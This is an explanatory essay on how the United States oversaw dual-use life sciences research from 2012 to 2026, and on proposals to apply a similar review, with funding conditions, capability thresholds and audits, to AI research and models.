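# Dual-use research of concern oversight as a template for reviewing AI research

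## How the United States reviewed misusable biology research under the 2012 and 2014 policies

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but produces results that others could use to do harm. A study of how a virus spreads between animals may help a health agency spot a coming pandemic, but it may also help someone cause one. In 2012 the United States government began requiring extra review of a small part of such work in the life sciences, which it called dual-use research of concern (DURC). Federal funding agencies ran the reviews at first. A second policy, in 2014, gave most of the daily work to universities and other research institutions. The government rewrote the rules in 2024 and again in 2026. Scholars have since proposed reviewing AI research, models and training data in much the same way.

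### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that occasionally infects people but does not spread easily between them. By late 2011, two research groups had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Both groups wanted to publish their papers. Defenders of the work argued that it showed which mutations to watch for in nature, while critics feared that the methods sections would serve as instructions for making the virus.

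The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government had set up in 2005 to advise it on such risks. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study by the country's main scientific advisory body, the board voted unanimously in December 2011 against publication unless the authors cut parts of their methods. It also asked for a way to share the missing details with researchers who had a legitimate need for them. Many scientists protested. The board also had no power to make the cuts, as the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, told it on the advice of lawyers. In March 2012 the board reversed itself and backed revised versions of both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6.

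Since a presidential directive of 1985, the government had held that fundamental research should stay open unless classified, and it had no tool short of classification for restricting a finished manuscript. The experiments were also over by the time the board saw the papers. The first DURC policy, which the government announced in the same month as the second vote, moved the decision to the point where an agency awards funding. The National Academies later endorsed that choice, finding that early intervention was more appropriate than intervention at publication, and probably more effective.

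### The three-part filter

The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness agency, gives the official definition of dual-use research of concern. The definition covers life sciences research that, based on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply. The misuse must also pose a significant threat, with broad potential consequences, to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

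Taken alone, that definition would leave every biologist guessing. The policies therefore put two simpler tests in front of it. First, the project had to involve at least one of 15 named agents and toxins, among them highly pathogenic bird flu, the Ebola and Marburg viruses, the smallpox virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and botulinum toxin. Second, the researcher had to expect the work to produce at least one of seven effects:

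- making the agent or toxin more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of vaccination;
- helping it resist preventive treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing the range of hosts it can infect;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent from the list.

Only a project that met both tests reached the third, which required reviewers to judge whether someone could directly misapply the result and cause serious harm. Work on a listed bacterium with a listed effect was not DURC if reviewers decided that someone could not. The H5N1 experiments would have easily met the first two tests, as expected, since the government issued them during the controversy over that research.

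### One project's path through the review

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded or were about to fund. Where a project counted as DURC, the agency had to agree with the researcher on a risk mitigation plan, which set written conditions for doing the work and communicating its results. If no plan was good enough, the agency could refuse or withdraw funding, or make classification a term of the grant. The 2014 policy kept these duties and added a layer of institutional oversight beneath them, on the reasoning, as ASPR puts it, that institutions know best what goes on in their own laboratories.

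Suppose a university microbiologist has a federal grant to study how a listed bacterium becomes resistant to a preventive drug. Under the 2014 policy, the review would go roughly as follows.

1. The microbiologist checks the project against the 15 agents and the seven effects, finds a match, and refers it to the university.
2. The university's institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people, takes it up. Many universities already have a biosafety committee, and the policy let them use all or part of it for this purpose.
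3. The IRE decides whether the work meets the DURC definition and weighs its risks against its benefits. A federal companion guide supplies the questions: what kind of misuse is possible, how easy it would be, what would follow from it, and what good the research might do.
4. If the answer is DURC, the IRE and the microbiologist draw up a risk mitigation plan. It might change the experiment's design, tighten security, add tests of whether existing medicines still work, or settle how and where the results will appear.
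5. The funding agency reviews the plan and approves it. The IRE then returns to the plan at intervals to see whether it still fits the work.

Agencies reported to the president's homeland security adviser twice a year, giving counts for each part of the filter and summarizing the risks and the measures taken.

A plan could also include voluntary redaction of a paper, which had been the subject of the 2011 dispute. According to the National Academies, no department or agency had reported using redaction as of June 2017. Perhaps the earlier steps made it unnecessary, but it is just as possible that nobody wanted to try it again, and the reports do not show which.

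### Money as the lever

Neither policy was a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that agencies wrote the requirements into the terms of grants and contracts, so an institution that broke them could lose current or future funding. The National Academies found that it was unclear whether an institution would face any other consequences. The First Amendment was another reason to work through funding. It sharply limits the government's power to restrict the communication of research that the government did not pay for, but allows more restriction, though not unlimited restriction, when the government did pay.

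If an institution took federal money for life sciences research, the 2014 policy covered its work with the 15 agents, even on projects funded from other sources. The policy did not cover companies that took no federal money, amateur biologists, or most laboratories abroad. A separate program, the Federal Select Agent Program, regulates private laboratories by statute, but it controls the possession and handling of listed pathogens and has no general rule on publishing results.

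The amount of risky research done without federal funding is unknown. When the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, asked White House officials how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded, they could not say, according to its report *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Agencies could not extend oversight to private research by changing their grant terms. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, concludes that covering such research would require new regulations under existing statutes or a new law.

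### The 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties, such as easier spread. After several safety lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014, the government stopped funding such research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it decided how to proceed. NIH identified 21 projects with affected experiments. In 2017, this led to a second review, run by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, in addition to the DURC process.

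The 2017 framework applied to any proposal that an HHS agency could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that is likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans and that results from enhancing either property. It had no list of agents, and it excluded pathogens as found in nature, surveillance and vaccine production. The funding agency referred such proposals to a multidisciplinary departmental group, which applied eight criteria, including that no safer method could answer the same question equally well and that the benefits to society justified the risks. The group made a recommendation, but the agency made the decision.

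### How the system performed

Public data on these reviews is limited. NIH officials told auditors that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). That figure covers only the first test. The number that also counted as DURC is in reports to the White House that HHS does not publish, so outsiders cannot work out what share of projects counted as DURC or how often a plan changed an experiment.

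Reviews under the 2017 framework are better documented, but there have been very few. By September 2022 the departmental group had reviewed three proposals, all from the same NIH institute and all on influenza. NIH funded two with added reporting conditions, and funded the third after the researchers switched to methods that no longer needed the review. By July 2025 the group had reviewed a fourth proposal, which received no funding.

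Four referrals in about eight years might mean that such research is rare, or that agencies were not referring everything they should, which worried GAO's auditors in 2023. The departmental group could review only what an agency chose to refer, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some readers would take the phrase to mean more likely than not and others to mean certain. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, yet the institute that made all the referrals had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. HHS also kept the group's membership confidential, citing threats against staff, so the auditors could not judge its expertise. They recommended that HHS set a standard for interpreting the phrase and disclose more about the reviewers and their methods. GAO reported that HHS had done neither as of December 2025.

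*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey sent to 1,096 biosafety and biosecurity staff in March and April 2024, while the older policies still applied. It analyzes answers from 520 respondents in the United States. About a quarter said that their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the policy's effectiveness at reducing risk at 2.80 on average and that of the 2017 framework at 2.65, both below the midpoint.

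The survey offers only suggestive evidence of how much time and money the oversight took, because it recorded impressions rather than hours or dollars. Academic staff rated the financial support for DURC oversight at 2.13 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the select agent rules, which have the force of law. They rated the difficulty of administering DURC oversight near the middle of the scale and, on average, saw its effect on research as neither good nor bad. The review therefore seems to have been manageable but underfunded. Only 20% of respondents from institutions with a single biosafety officer said that their workplace reviewed experiments beyond those the policy required, compared with 56% where the team had five or more. Many respondents skipped questions, and all of them were describing their own employers.

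### What the lists missed, and the case for them

The National Academies found that the filter missed concerns in newer fields such as synthetic biology, genome editing and computational modeling, where the danger may have nothing to do with any of the 15 agents. The list of agents also included no coronavirus, so work on the virus that causes COVID-19 never triggered mandatory DURC review under these policies. The National Academies also found that the filter probably held back some research on listed pathogens more than security required. Institutions could look beyond the lists, and about half of the academic respondents to the 2024 survey said theirs did. But the government did not oversee those extra reviews, and the National Academies noted that institutions had no system for sharing good practices.

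Replacing the lists with a general description of danger does not solve the problem, as the 2017 framework showed. NIH decided that the framework did not cover a grant for work on bat coronaviruses, partly because nobody had shown that the new viruses could infect humans. The government's biosecurity board later warned that because the framework emphasized pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent, reviewers could overlook some research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

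A list makes the first check of a proposal quick and predictable. Researchers know before applying whether the rules cover their work, a single biosafety officer can check a proposal in minutes, and two universities will usually get the same result. Without a list, reviewers have to rely on judgment, and expert judgment in this area varies a great deal. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, gave 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students descriptions of four real student projects, none of which involved a listed agent or effect, along with questions adapted from the federal companion guide. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project. On two of the four projects, their risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts picked at random agreed on only about 60% of the possible safety measures,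 and the experts' risk ratings varied no less than the students' did.

Two of the eight experts who reviewed one of the projects would have stopped it. If those eight are typical, the chance that a five-member institutional review entity includes nobody of that opinion is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or about 24%. For another project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is about 51%. Whether anyone argued for stopping a project would therefore depend on who sat on the committee.

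The study probably overstates how much reviewers disagree in practice. Its experts worked alone, could not question the researchers, and assessed borderline projects chosen because they had raised concern. Still, borderline projects are the ones that reviewers must judge for themselves, because a list does not settle them. As one remedy, Greene and colleagues suggest finding the points on which reviewers already agree, such as stronger security for work on psychoactive compounds, and making them standing rules so that committees need not debate them again.

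## The 2024 policy, its 2026 replacement and their treatment of computational research

In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) merged the DURC reviews and the 2017 framework into a single *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, with a much longer list of agents, a definition of "reasonably anticipated", and some advice about computational models. Institutions had a year to prepare, but an executive order overtook the policy one day before that year ended, and a stricter policy replaced it in July 2026.

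### Two categories of research

Category 1 succeeded DURC and kept its three tests, with a longer list of agents and nine effects. The list covered every agent and toxin that the Federal Select Agent Program regulates, the most dangerous human pathogens in NIH's classification, and most of those in the level below. The checklist in the policy's *Implementation Guidance* (United States Government, 2024) has more than 80 entries, up from 15. The entries include the viruses that cause SARS, MERS and COVID-19.

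The nine effects mostly restated the earlier seven in more detail, but explicitly included producing a new toxin and making a harmless microbe virulent. The policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", as GAO's auditors had wanted HHS to do. The definition covered effects that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excluded those they thought possible but highly unlikely.

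Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). A PEPP is a pathogen that experiments have made spread more easily, cause worse disease or get past existing immunity, so that it may seriously threaten public health, the health system or national security. Category 2 also covered work with extinct pandemic pathogens, such as the 1918 influenza virus. It had no list of agents, and its threshold was lower than the 2017 framework's. A virus no longer had to be "highly" virulent; moderate disease was enough if the virus was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably.

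For Category 1 research, the funding agency weighed the institution's assessment and risk mitigation plan, and a senior civil servant made the final funding decision. Category 2 proposals went to the agency's parent department, where a multidisciplinary group reviewed them and made a recommendation. An official at or just below the rank of assistant secretary then decided. Experiments in either category could not start until the agency had approved the risk mitigation plan.

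### Voluntary advice on computational models

Section 6.2.2 of the policy dealt separately with in silico research, which is done purely by computation. It encouraged institutions to oversee such work, whoever funded it, if it could produce models "directly enabling the design of a PEPP or a novel biological agent or toxin". An institution would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, if necessary, plan how to share the results and datasets.

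Part J.2 of the *Implementation Guidance* put in silico research outside the policy's scope and described its advice on such research as voluntary. It gave a fairly precise example of what to look for, a tool designed to predict which genetic or protein changes would make a pandemic pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at escaping antibodies. Researchers building such a tool could work through the same questions as for a laboratory project, then publish in full, in part or not at all.

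The guidance also said that best practices in this field were still being developed. It invited institutions to consult their funding agency, but the agencies' reporting duties covered only Category 1 and Category 2 research, so the government would have had no regular way of learning whether universities followed the advice.

### The executive order and the paused projects

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on May 5, 2025. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Until then, agencies were to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The order defined this research by seven outcomes, much like the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but did not include a list of agents. Agencies were to immediately end funding for such work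 in China and other "countries of concern."

On June 18 NIH announced that it would terminate the foreign projects and suspend others. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on why the new rules are controversial, reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. That is a strange result for a rule prompted by fear of pandemics, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and the 2024 policy had expressly left the bacterium off its Category 1 list. Without a list, an experiment that produces drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria matches one of the seven outcomes, and whether the rule covers it then depends on how an official interprets "significant societal consequences".

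The 120 days ran out on September 2, 2025, without a new policy. The government released the replacement, dated July 20, 2026, on July 28, almost eleven months late.

### Whether the 2024 policy was ever in force

University pages differ on which rules applied in the meantime. According to the University of Georgia's information sheet *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*, the 2024 policy took effect on May 6, 2025. According to the University of Illinois' *White House Issues Executive Order*, the older DURC policies and the 2017 framework remained in place.

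The 2024 policy never took effect at NIH. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on May 7, rescinded the agency's plan to apply the policy and called the policy itself "proposed". NIH's announcement *White House Issues Executive Order on Improving the Safety and Security* (2025) describes the executive order as superseding an implementation "previously set to take effect today".

The position at other agencies is less clear. The executive order neither revoked the 2024 policy nor postponed its start date, so the date formally still applied. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reported that by May 9 no agency except NIH had told institutions how it would carry out the order. The University of California advised its campuses to follow the 2024 rules for any funder that had not withdrawn them,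 according to UCSB's *Impact of EO on DURC-PEPP Policy Implementation*. This advice was sensibly cautious, but it does not show that any funder was enforcing the rules.

The 2024 policy worked through grant terms, so it applied only if an agency wrote it into an award. None of these notices shows an agency doing so. In June 2026, ASPR was still describing the scope of the 2012 and 2014 policies and said only that a 2024 policy "was developed". The 2024 policy most likely governed few grants or none. The 2026 policy replaced it and all three older documents, so the uncertainty affects only the about fourteen months in between.

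### From case-by-case approval to a prohibition

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) replaced the 2024 policy. Under the earlier rules, a risky experiment could go ahead if officials thought the benefits justified the risks and the plan was good enough. The 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research outright. It covers any biological agent, an approach it describes as "risk-based" instead of "list-based".

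Research counts as DGOF if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could also have significant negative consequences for society. The policy adds the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The H5N1 ferret experiments of 2011 would almost certainly have been ineligible for funding under this policy.

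There is a second class, potential DGOF research, which "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes. Agencies may fund it after a new review:

1. Before applying, the researcher assesses the project and attests in writing whether it is DGOF or potential DGOF research. A designated university official certifies the application.
2. If it may be either, the researcher and the institutional review entity (IRE) prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
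3. If the agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan used to set conditions for doing risky work. Now it has to show how the team will keep the project from becoming DGOF research.
4. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single body for the whole federal government, checks that the project is not DGOF research and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. The agency then decides.

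The ITPRB must provide its members' names and publish an annual report on its recommendations, whereas HHS had kept the membership of its earlier group confidential. Each year it may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work is not of concern. This addresses a weakness of the older system, in which reviewers saw only what someone chose to refer. But the policy sets no minimum audit rate. Even at the full 25%, a single mistaken attestation would have a 75% chance of escaping a random audit, though a university that made ten would have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of having none of them audited.

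Penalties are also heavier. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules may lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Award terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, so an institution that falsely certifies compliance could be liable under the False Claims Act. An institution with federal life sciences funding must evaluate all its life sciences research, including privately funded projects, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work that the federal government does not fund.

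### Reactions to the ban

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them is Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight. According to 虎嗅网, he thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, goes further and sees the policy as an attempt to chill all research connected with infectious disease.

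The scope of the prohibition depends on the term "substantial risk", which the policy never defines. The scope table permits potential DGOF research after review, but the definition of a risk mitigation plan rules out using one to allow such research. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the benefits of work toward medical countermeasures against its possible harms, so a judgment about benefits may decide whether the prohibition applies.

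Supporters value the policy's firmness. Salgado (2026), in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, who welcomed the first explicit federal prohibition and called the policy a "paradigm shift". Salgado backs the ban believing that gain-of-function research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which scientists dispute, but the case for a ban does not depend on that claim. If some experiments are never worth the risk, it is safer to rule them out in advance than to rely on every committee to refuse them, especially when experts disagree as much as Greene and colleagues found. But a ban works only if people can tell what it covers. Otherwise, committees that used to disagree about whether a project was worth doing will disagree about whether it is DGOF research.

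### What has happened since July 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the ITPRB and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to institutions. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. There seems to have been no news of the review body or the guidance by early December, although an agency could have published guidance without attracting coverage. The policy's opening section allows 180 days for the guidance, but later text allows 120, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also uses 120.

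The delay most affects researchers whose projects are on hold, because NIH has said the suspension will last until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Universities must set up their IREs, name a contact official and put training and procedures in place by January 16, 2027. In August the University of South Alabama was telling its researchers that procedures and training would follow once agency guidance was available.

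### "Not prohibited" is not "out of scope"

The 2026 policy deals with computation in a single paragraph. It applies to proposals that include plans to make or modify an agent in a way that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research, even if the design came from a computer. Purely computational research, including the development of models and their use to design new agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI, but the policy gives the group no power to review or stop a project.

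This differs from the 2024 policy, which left in silico research out of scope. The 2026 definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and universities with federal funding must evaluate all such research. A computational biologist applying for a federal grant therefore still has to make an attestation. It will usually be negative, because DGOF research is research "with a biological agent", and a model is not a biological agent. This is open to argument, however, because the policy counts an "information hazard", or harm from the spread of knowledge, among the possible consequences for society. The policy also subjects potential DGOF research to review but does not prohibit it, so an agency might send a model to the ITPRB without contradicting the clause. The agencies will have to settle this in their guidance.

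In another respect, the new policy is less demanding than the old one, with no equivalent of the 2024 advice to review risky models voluntarily and consider withholding them. Its only firm restriction on computation depends on who takes part, so a domestic team may build a model that designs viruses, but an agency may not fund even a harmless protein model if part of the work takes place in a country of concern. The policy also requires IRE members to know the life sciences. The fields of expertise it lists for the ITPRB include cybersecurity but not machine learning, though the body may add others.

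### A protein model under each set of rules

Suppose a university team with an NIH grant trains a protein model on viral sequences. The model predicts which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies. These predictions are useful to vaccine designers and to anyone who wants to defeat a vaccine. The team does no laboratory work and plans to release the model's weights, the learned parameters that let anyone run and modify the model.

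The 2014 policy would probably have required nothing of the team, so any review would have been the university's choice. Some of the sequences might have come from a listed virus such as Ebola, but the team would have handled only data, and the policy's criteria were written for experiments.

The 2024 policy would not have required anything of the team either, so they could have posted everything online. But the policy's advice fits this case closely, because predicting antibody escape is one of the examples in the guidance. The policy would have encouraged the team to take the project to its IRE before starting and to consider how much to publish. The team might, for example, have published a paper describing the model and its accuracy without releasing the weights.

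Under the 2026 policy, the team must attest that the project is not DGOF research, and the university must certify the application. Unless agency guidance says otherwise, the team can then train the model and release the weights, provided that no entity of concern is involved. But the agency would have to refuse a proposal to build the mutated viruses in a laboratory, or send it to the ITPRB, because escape from immunity is one of the seven outcomes. By then the weights might already be public. Nobody could undo the release, and laboratories that take no federal money could use the weights.

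If a company with no federal funds trains the same model, none of the three policies requires it to do anything. The 2014 policy did not apply to such a company. The 2024 advice applied regardless of who paid, so it encouraged the company to do the same as the university. The 2026 policy strongly encourages organizations without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later seek federal grants or contracts. But that passage concerns the research in the policy's scope table, which probably does not include a model on its own. The passage would matter if the company went on to make the viruses, and the select agent rules would apply if the virus was on their list. A footnote to the policy acknowledges that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require new legislation. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately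 funded research within 180 days, and the 2026 policy leaves an interagency working group to explore the subject.

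## Proposals to review general-purpose AI research in the same way

None of the biology policies covers research on general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose or computer code. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), researchers at the French center CEA-Saclay, proposed extending the DURC approach to this field in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*.

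### The case for extending the definition

Grinbaum and Adomaitis begin by suggesting that the term "dual use" should refer only to technologies whose misuse could clearly do harm on a large scale, because almost anything can do harm in the wrong hands. A kitchen knife, for example, has good and bad uses, but nobody holds its maker responsible for a stabbing.

They take their definition of DURC from the Fink Report, a 2004 National Research Council study, and find nothing in it that would exclude computing. The federal policies limited a very similar definition to the life sciences, but without that restriction it would apply to software unchanged.

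Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that AI systems can be compared to dangerous microbes even though microbes exist in nature and people build AI systems, because the altered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either. They also find biology a closer comparison than nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and a government's effort. By 2023 small research teams could cheaply copy and adapt a capable language model, much as standardized genetic parts had earlier opened synthetic biology to amateurs. This is less true of the most capable models, which require a large company's resources to build.

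The core of the proposal is a table that rewrites the seven effects from the biology rules for generative AI. Four of its rows, in shortened form, are:

| Effect in biology | Version for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Models can produce persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, or strengthen cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or vaccination | Models improve faster than countermeasures such as fact-checking and content moderation |
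| Changes the range of hosts an agent can infect | Models are cheap to copy, so more people can misuse them |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | People come to depend on AI-generated content, so abuse does more damage |

The left column describes what an experiment might do to a particular microbe, while the right column mostly describes language models in general. The entries sometimes match only loosely. For example, host range, which concerns who can fall ill, is paired with an entry about who can attack. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on generative AI as a whole can count as DURC. They do not want to prohibit such research, and they think the label could lead to voluntary commitments or industry bodies instead of rigid regulation.

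### What they recommend, and the limits they admit

Their recommendations are:

- test models for deliberate abuse with standard benchmarks, and have independent people probe them for unintended harm;
- check training datasets for bias and quality;
- put hidden watermarks in machine-generated text, so that readers can find out where it came from;
- avoid filtering so heavily that the models' language becomes sterile;
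- set out how developers, users and others share responsibility for what a model does.

The proposal uses the biology policies' definition and criteria but leaves out most of their procedure. Of the measures it lists, only the testing is close to what a DURC committee does. None of them creates a committee, requires approval before work starts, or allows anyone to withhold a result.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit several limits. Restrictions could keep models offline and make work harder for less established teams. They say the biology guidance made little lasting impression on scientists, partly because they had to imagine scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". Experts already disagree about the benefits of gain-of-function work, and the benefits of a model built for no particular purpose are even harder to estimate. Governments also lack their usual influence through funding,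 since private companies pay for most of the work and developers are spread across many countries. Even so, Grinbaum and Adomaitis see symbolic and political value in the label, because it would show that governments recognize how much language models affect society.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI, that an ethics review with no power to block anything may do harm, because institutions can treat it as a substitute for a decision. They want a veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication. In their simple model, the enforceable fraction of responsibility in a chain of *n* actors is α^(n−1)/n, where α is the chance that each actor coordinates with the others. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the fraction is about 13%. They assume that a veto raises it to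 100%, so the model illustrates their argument but is not evidence for it.

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues that because AI is difficult to govern, researchers need to consider misuse early in a project. Brenneis suggests tools including checklists, research ethics committees and pre-registration (recording a study's plan before the work begins).

### A review that has run at Stanford

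Stanford University has run a similar review, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), since 2020. It covers applications for AI project funding from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Universities already have review boards for research on human subjects, but under federal rules, those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so most AI research never reaches them.

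*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal that sets out the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and the design choices that would reduce those risks. The institute judges the proposals on merit and sends those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, usually one close to the field and one from a different discipline. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then clears the project or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. The institute makes the final decision on funding, but it releases no money until the process is complete.

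In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the researchers' choice of people to consult, dual use, and who was represented in the data.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and the share was 67% among those whom the panel had asked to respond. All were willing to go through the review again, and many said in interviews that they wanted more guidance on thinking about risks. The figures are encouraging, but Bernstein and colleagues had not measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review. The survey also left out the six large projects, all of which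 had to revise their plans.

By November 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the process had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million and involved more than 250 researchers. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires a one-page ESR statement from applicants for grants of up to $75,000.

The ESR uses funding to enforce review, as the DURC policies did, but its aim is much broader. DURC review picks out a few projects that could cause severe harm through misuse. The ESR covers every project the institute wants to fund, and many of the harms it considers would come from ordinary use. For example, ESR reviewers asked a team building AI tutors whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present.

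The panel was fairly lenient when misuse did come up. One team proposed building models to analyze satellite and other remote images for sustainability work, and warned that authoritarian states might use them for surveillance. The team thought this added little risk because such states could already collect the data they needed. The panelists replied that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, and suggested studying how people in each area were already under surveillance. They then cleared the project without asking for a response. That may have been right for a small grant, but a DURC committee would have had to judge whether the threat was serious and, if so, write conditions into the project.

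### Which projects would qualify

The rewritten effects cover almost everything. A cheaper way to train language models lets more people misuse them, so it matches the row on host range. A better model for a language with few speakers makes more people depend on AI-generated text, so it matches the row on susceptibility. In biology, the list of 15 agents excluded most projects before anyone considered the effects. Without such a list, nearly every language-model project would need expert judgment, and Greene and colleagues found that even experienced reviewers disagreed widely at that stage.

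The Stanford panel manages without a filter because the institute sends it only a few dozen proposals a year. A national system could not rely on receiving so few. A more promising approach is to replace the list of agents with a list of measured abilities. Reviewers would choose a dangerous task, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, and set a score above which a model needs review. Two institutions running the same test should get similar results, which is the main advantage of a list. This approach would also give a definite use to the benchmarks that Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend.

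Thresholds also have weaknesses. A score depends partly on how hard the testers try, and a new training method has no score until someone trains a model with it. Thresholds can also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for, as the agent list omitted coronaviruses. But they at least separate some projects from others, which the rewritten effects barely do.

### Companies without federal grants

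Private companies build the leading models with their own money, so conditions on federal grants would not apply to most of that work. The 2026 biology policy has limited power over privately funded research for the same reason. Congress could pass a law requiring review regardless of who funds the research, as it has for the possession of dangerous pathogens. Such a law would cover several of the most important developers, though not those in other countries.

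Outside audits could come sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The commitments are voluntary. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

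Auditors usually check whether a company has followed its procedures, whereas a DURC committee decides whether a particular project should go ahead and on what terms. If a company has a review process, audits could show whether it sends its risky projects to review, much as the new federal review body may audit researchers' declarations in biology.

Companies could set up a similar review without relying on federal grants. Microsoft has run an ethics review program for its research since 2013, and Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make new staff positions conditional on review, as Stanford does with grants. Making computing time conditional on review might work better, because nobody can train a large model without it. However, the company would be judging its own projects while under pressure from competitors.

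### Reviewing a model before it exists

After the H5N1 dispute, the government began reviewing research before funding it. A review at that stage may come too early for general-purpose AI, because developers often do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it. A proposal to train a larger model on more data may look much the same whether the result is a better writing assistant or a model that is good at hacking. The 2024 biology policy relied on what experts would expect from an experiment, but experts may have no firm expectation of what a new AI model will be able to do.

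Reviewing a project at several stages would help. Before training, a committee could examine the project's purpose and data and record what the team expects, as in the pre-registration Brenneis suggests. After training, testers could compare the model with the agreed thresholds while only a few people have access to it. A final check before release could determine whether the public gets the weights or can only use the model through the company's service, where the company can still withdraw it.

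Dual-use research oversight already includes repeated review. University committees had to revisit their risk mitigation plans at intervals, and the Stanford panel reviews projects again through their annual reports. But a year between reviews is too long for AI, since a company can train and release a model in less time. The later checks also require access to unreleased models, which few university committees would have. By the time of those checks, the developer has already spent the money on training and will be reluctant to accept a refusal, so it would be wise to agree before training on what happens if the model crosses a threshold.

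### Publication and the cryptography case

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders depends on the field. A software company can often fix a flaw soon after learning of it, but no health agency can quickly protect a population from a new virus. Publication rules copied from biology could therefore be too strict for some AI research.

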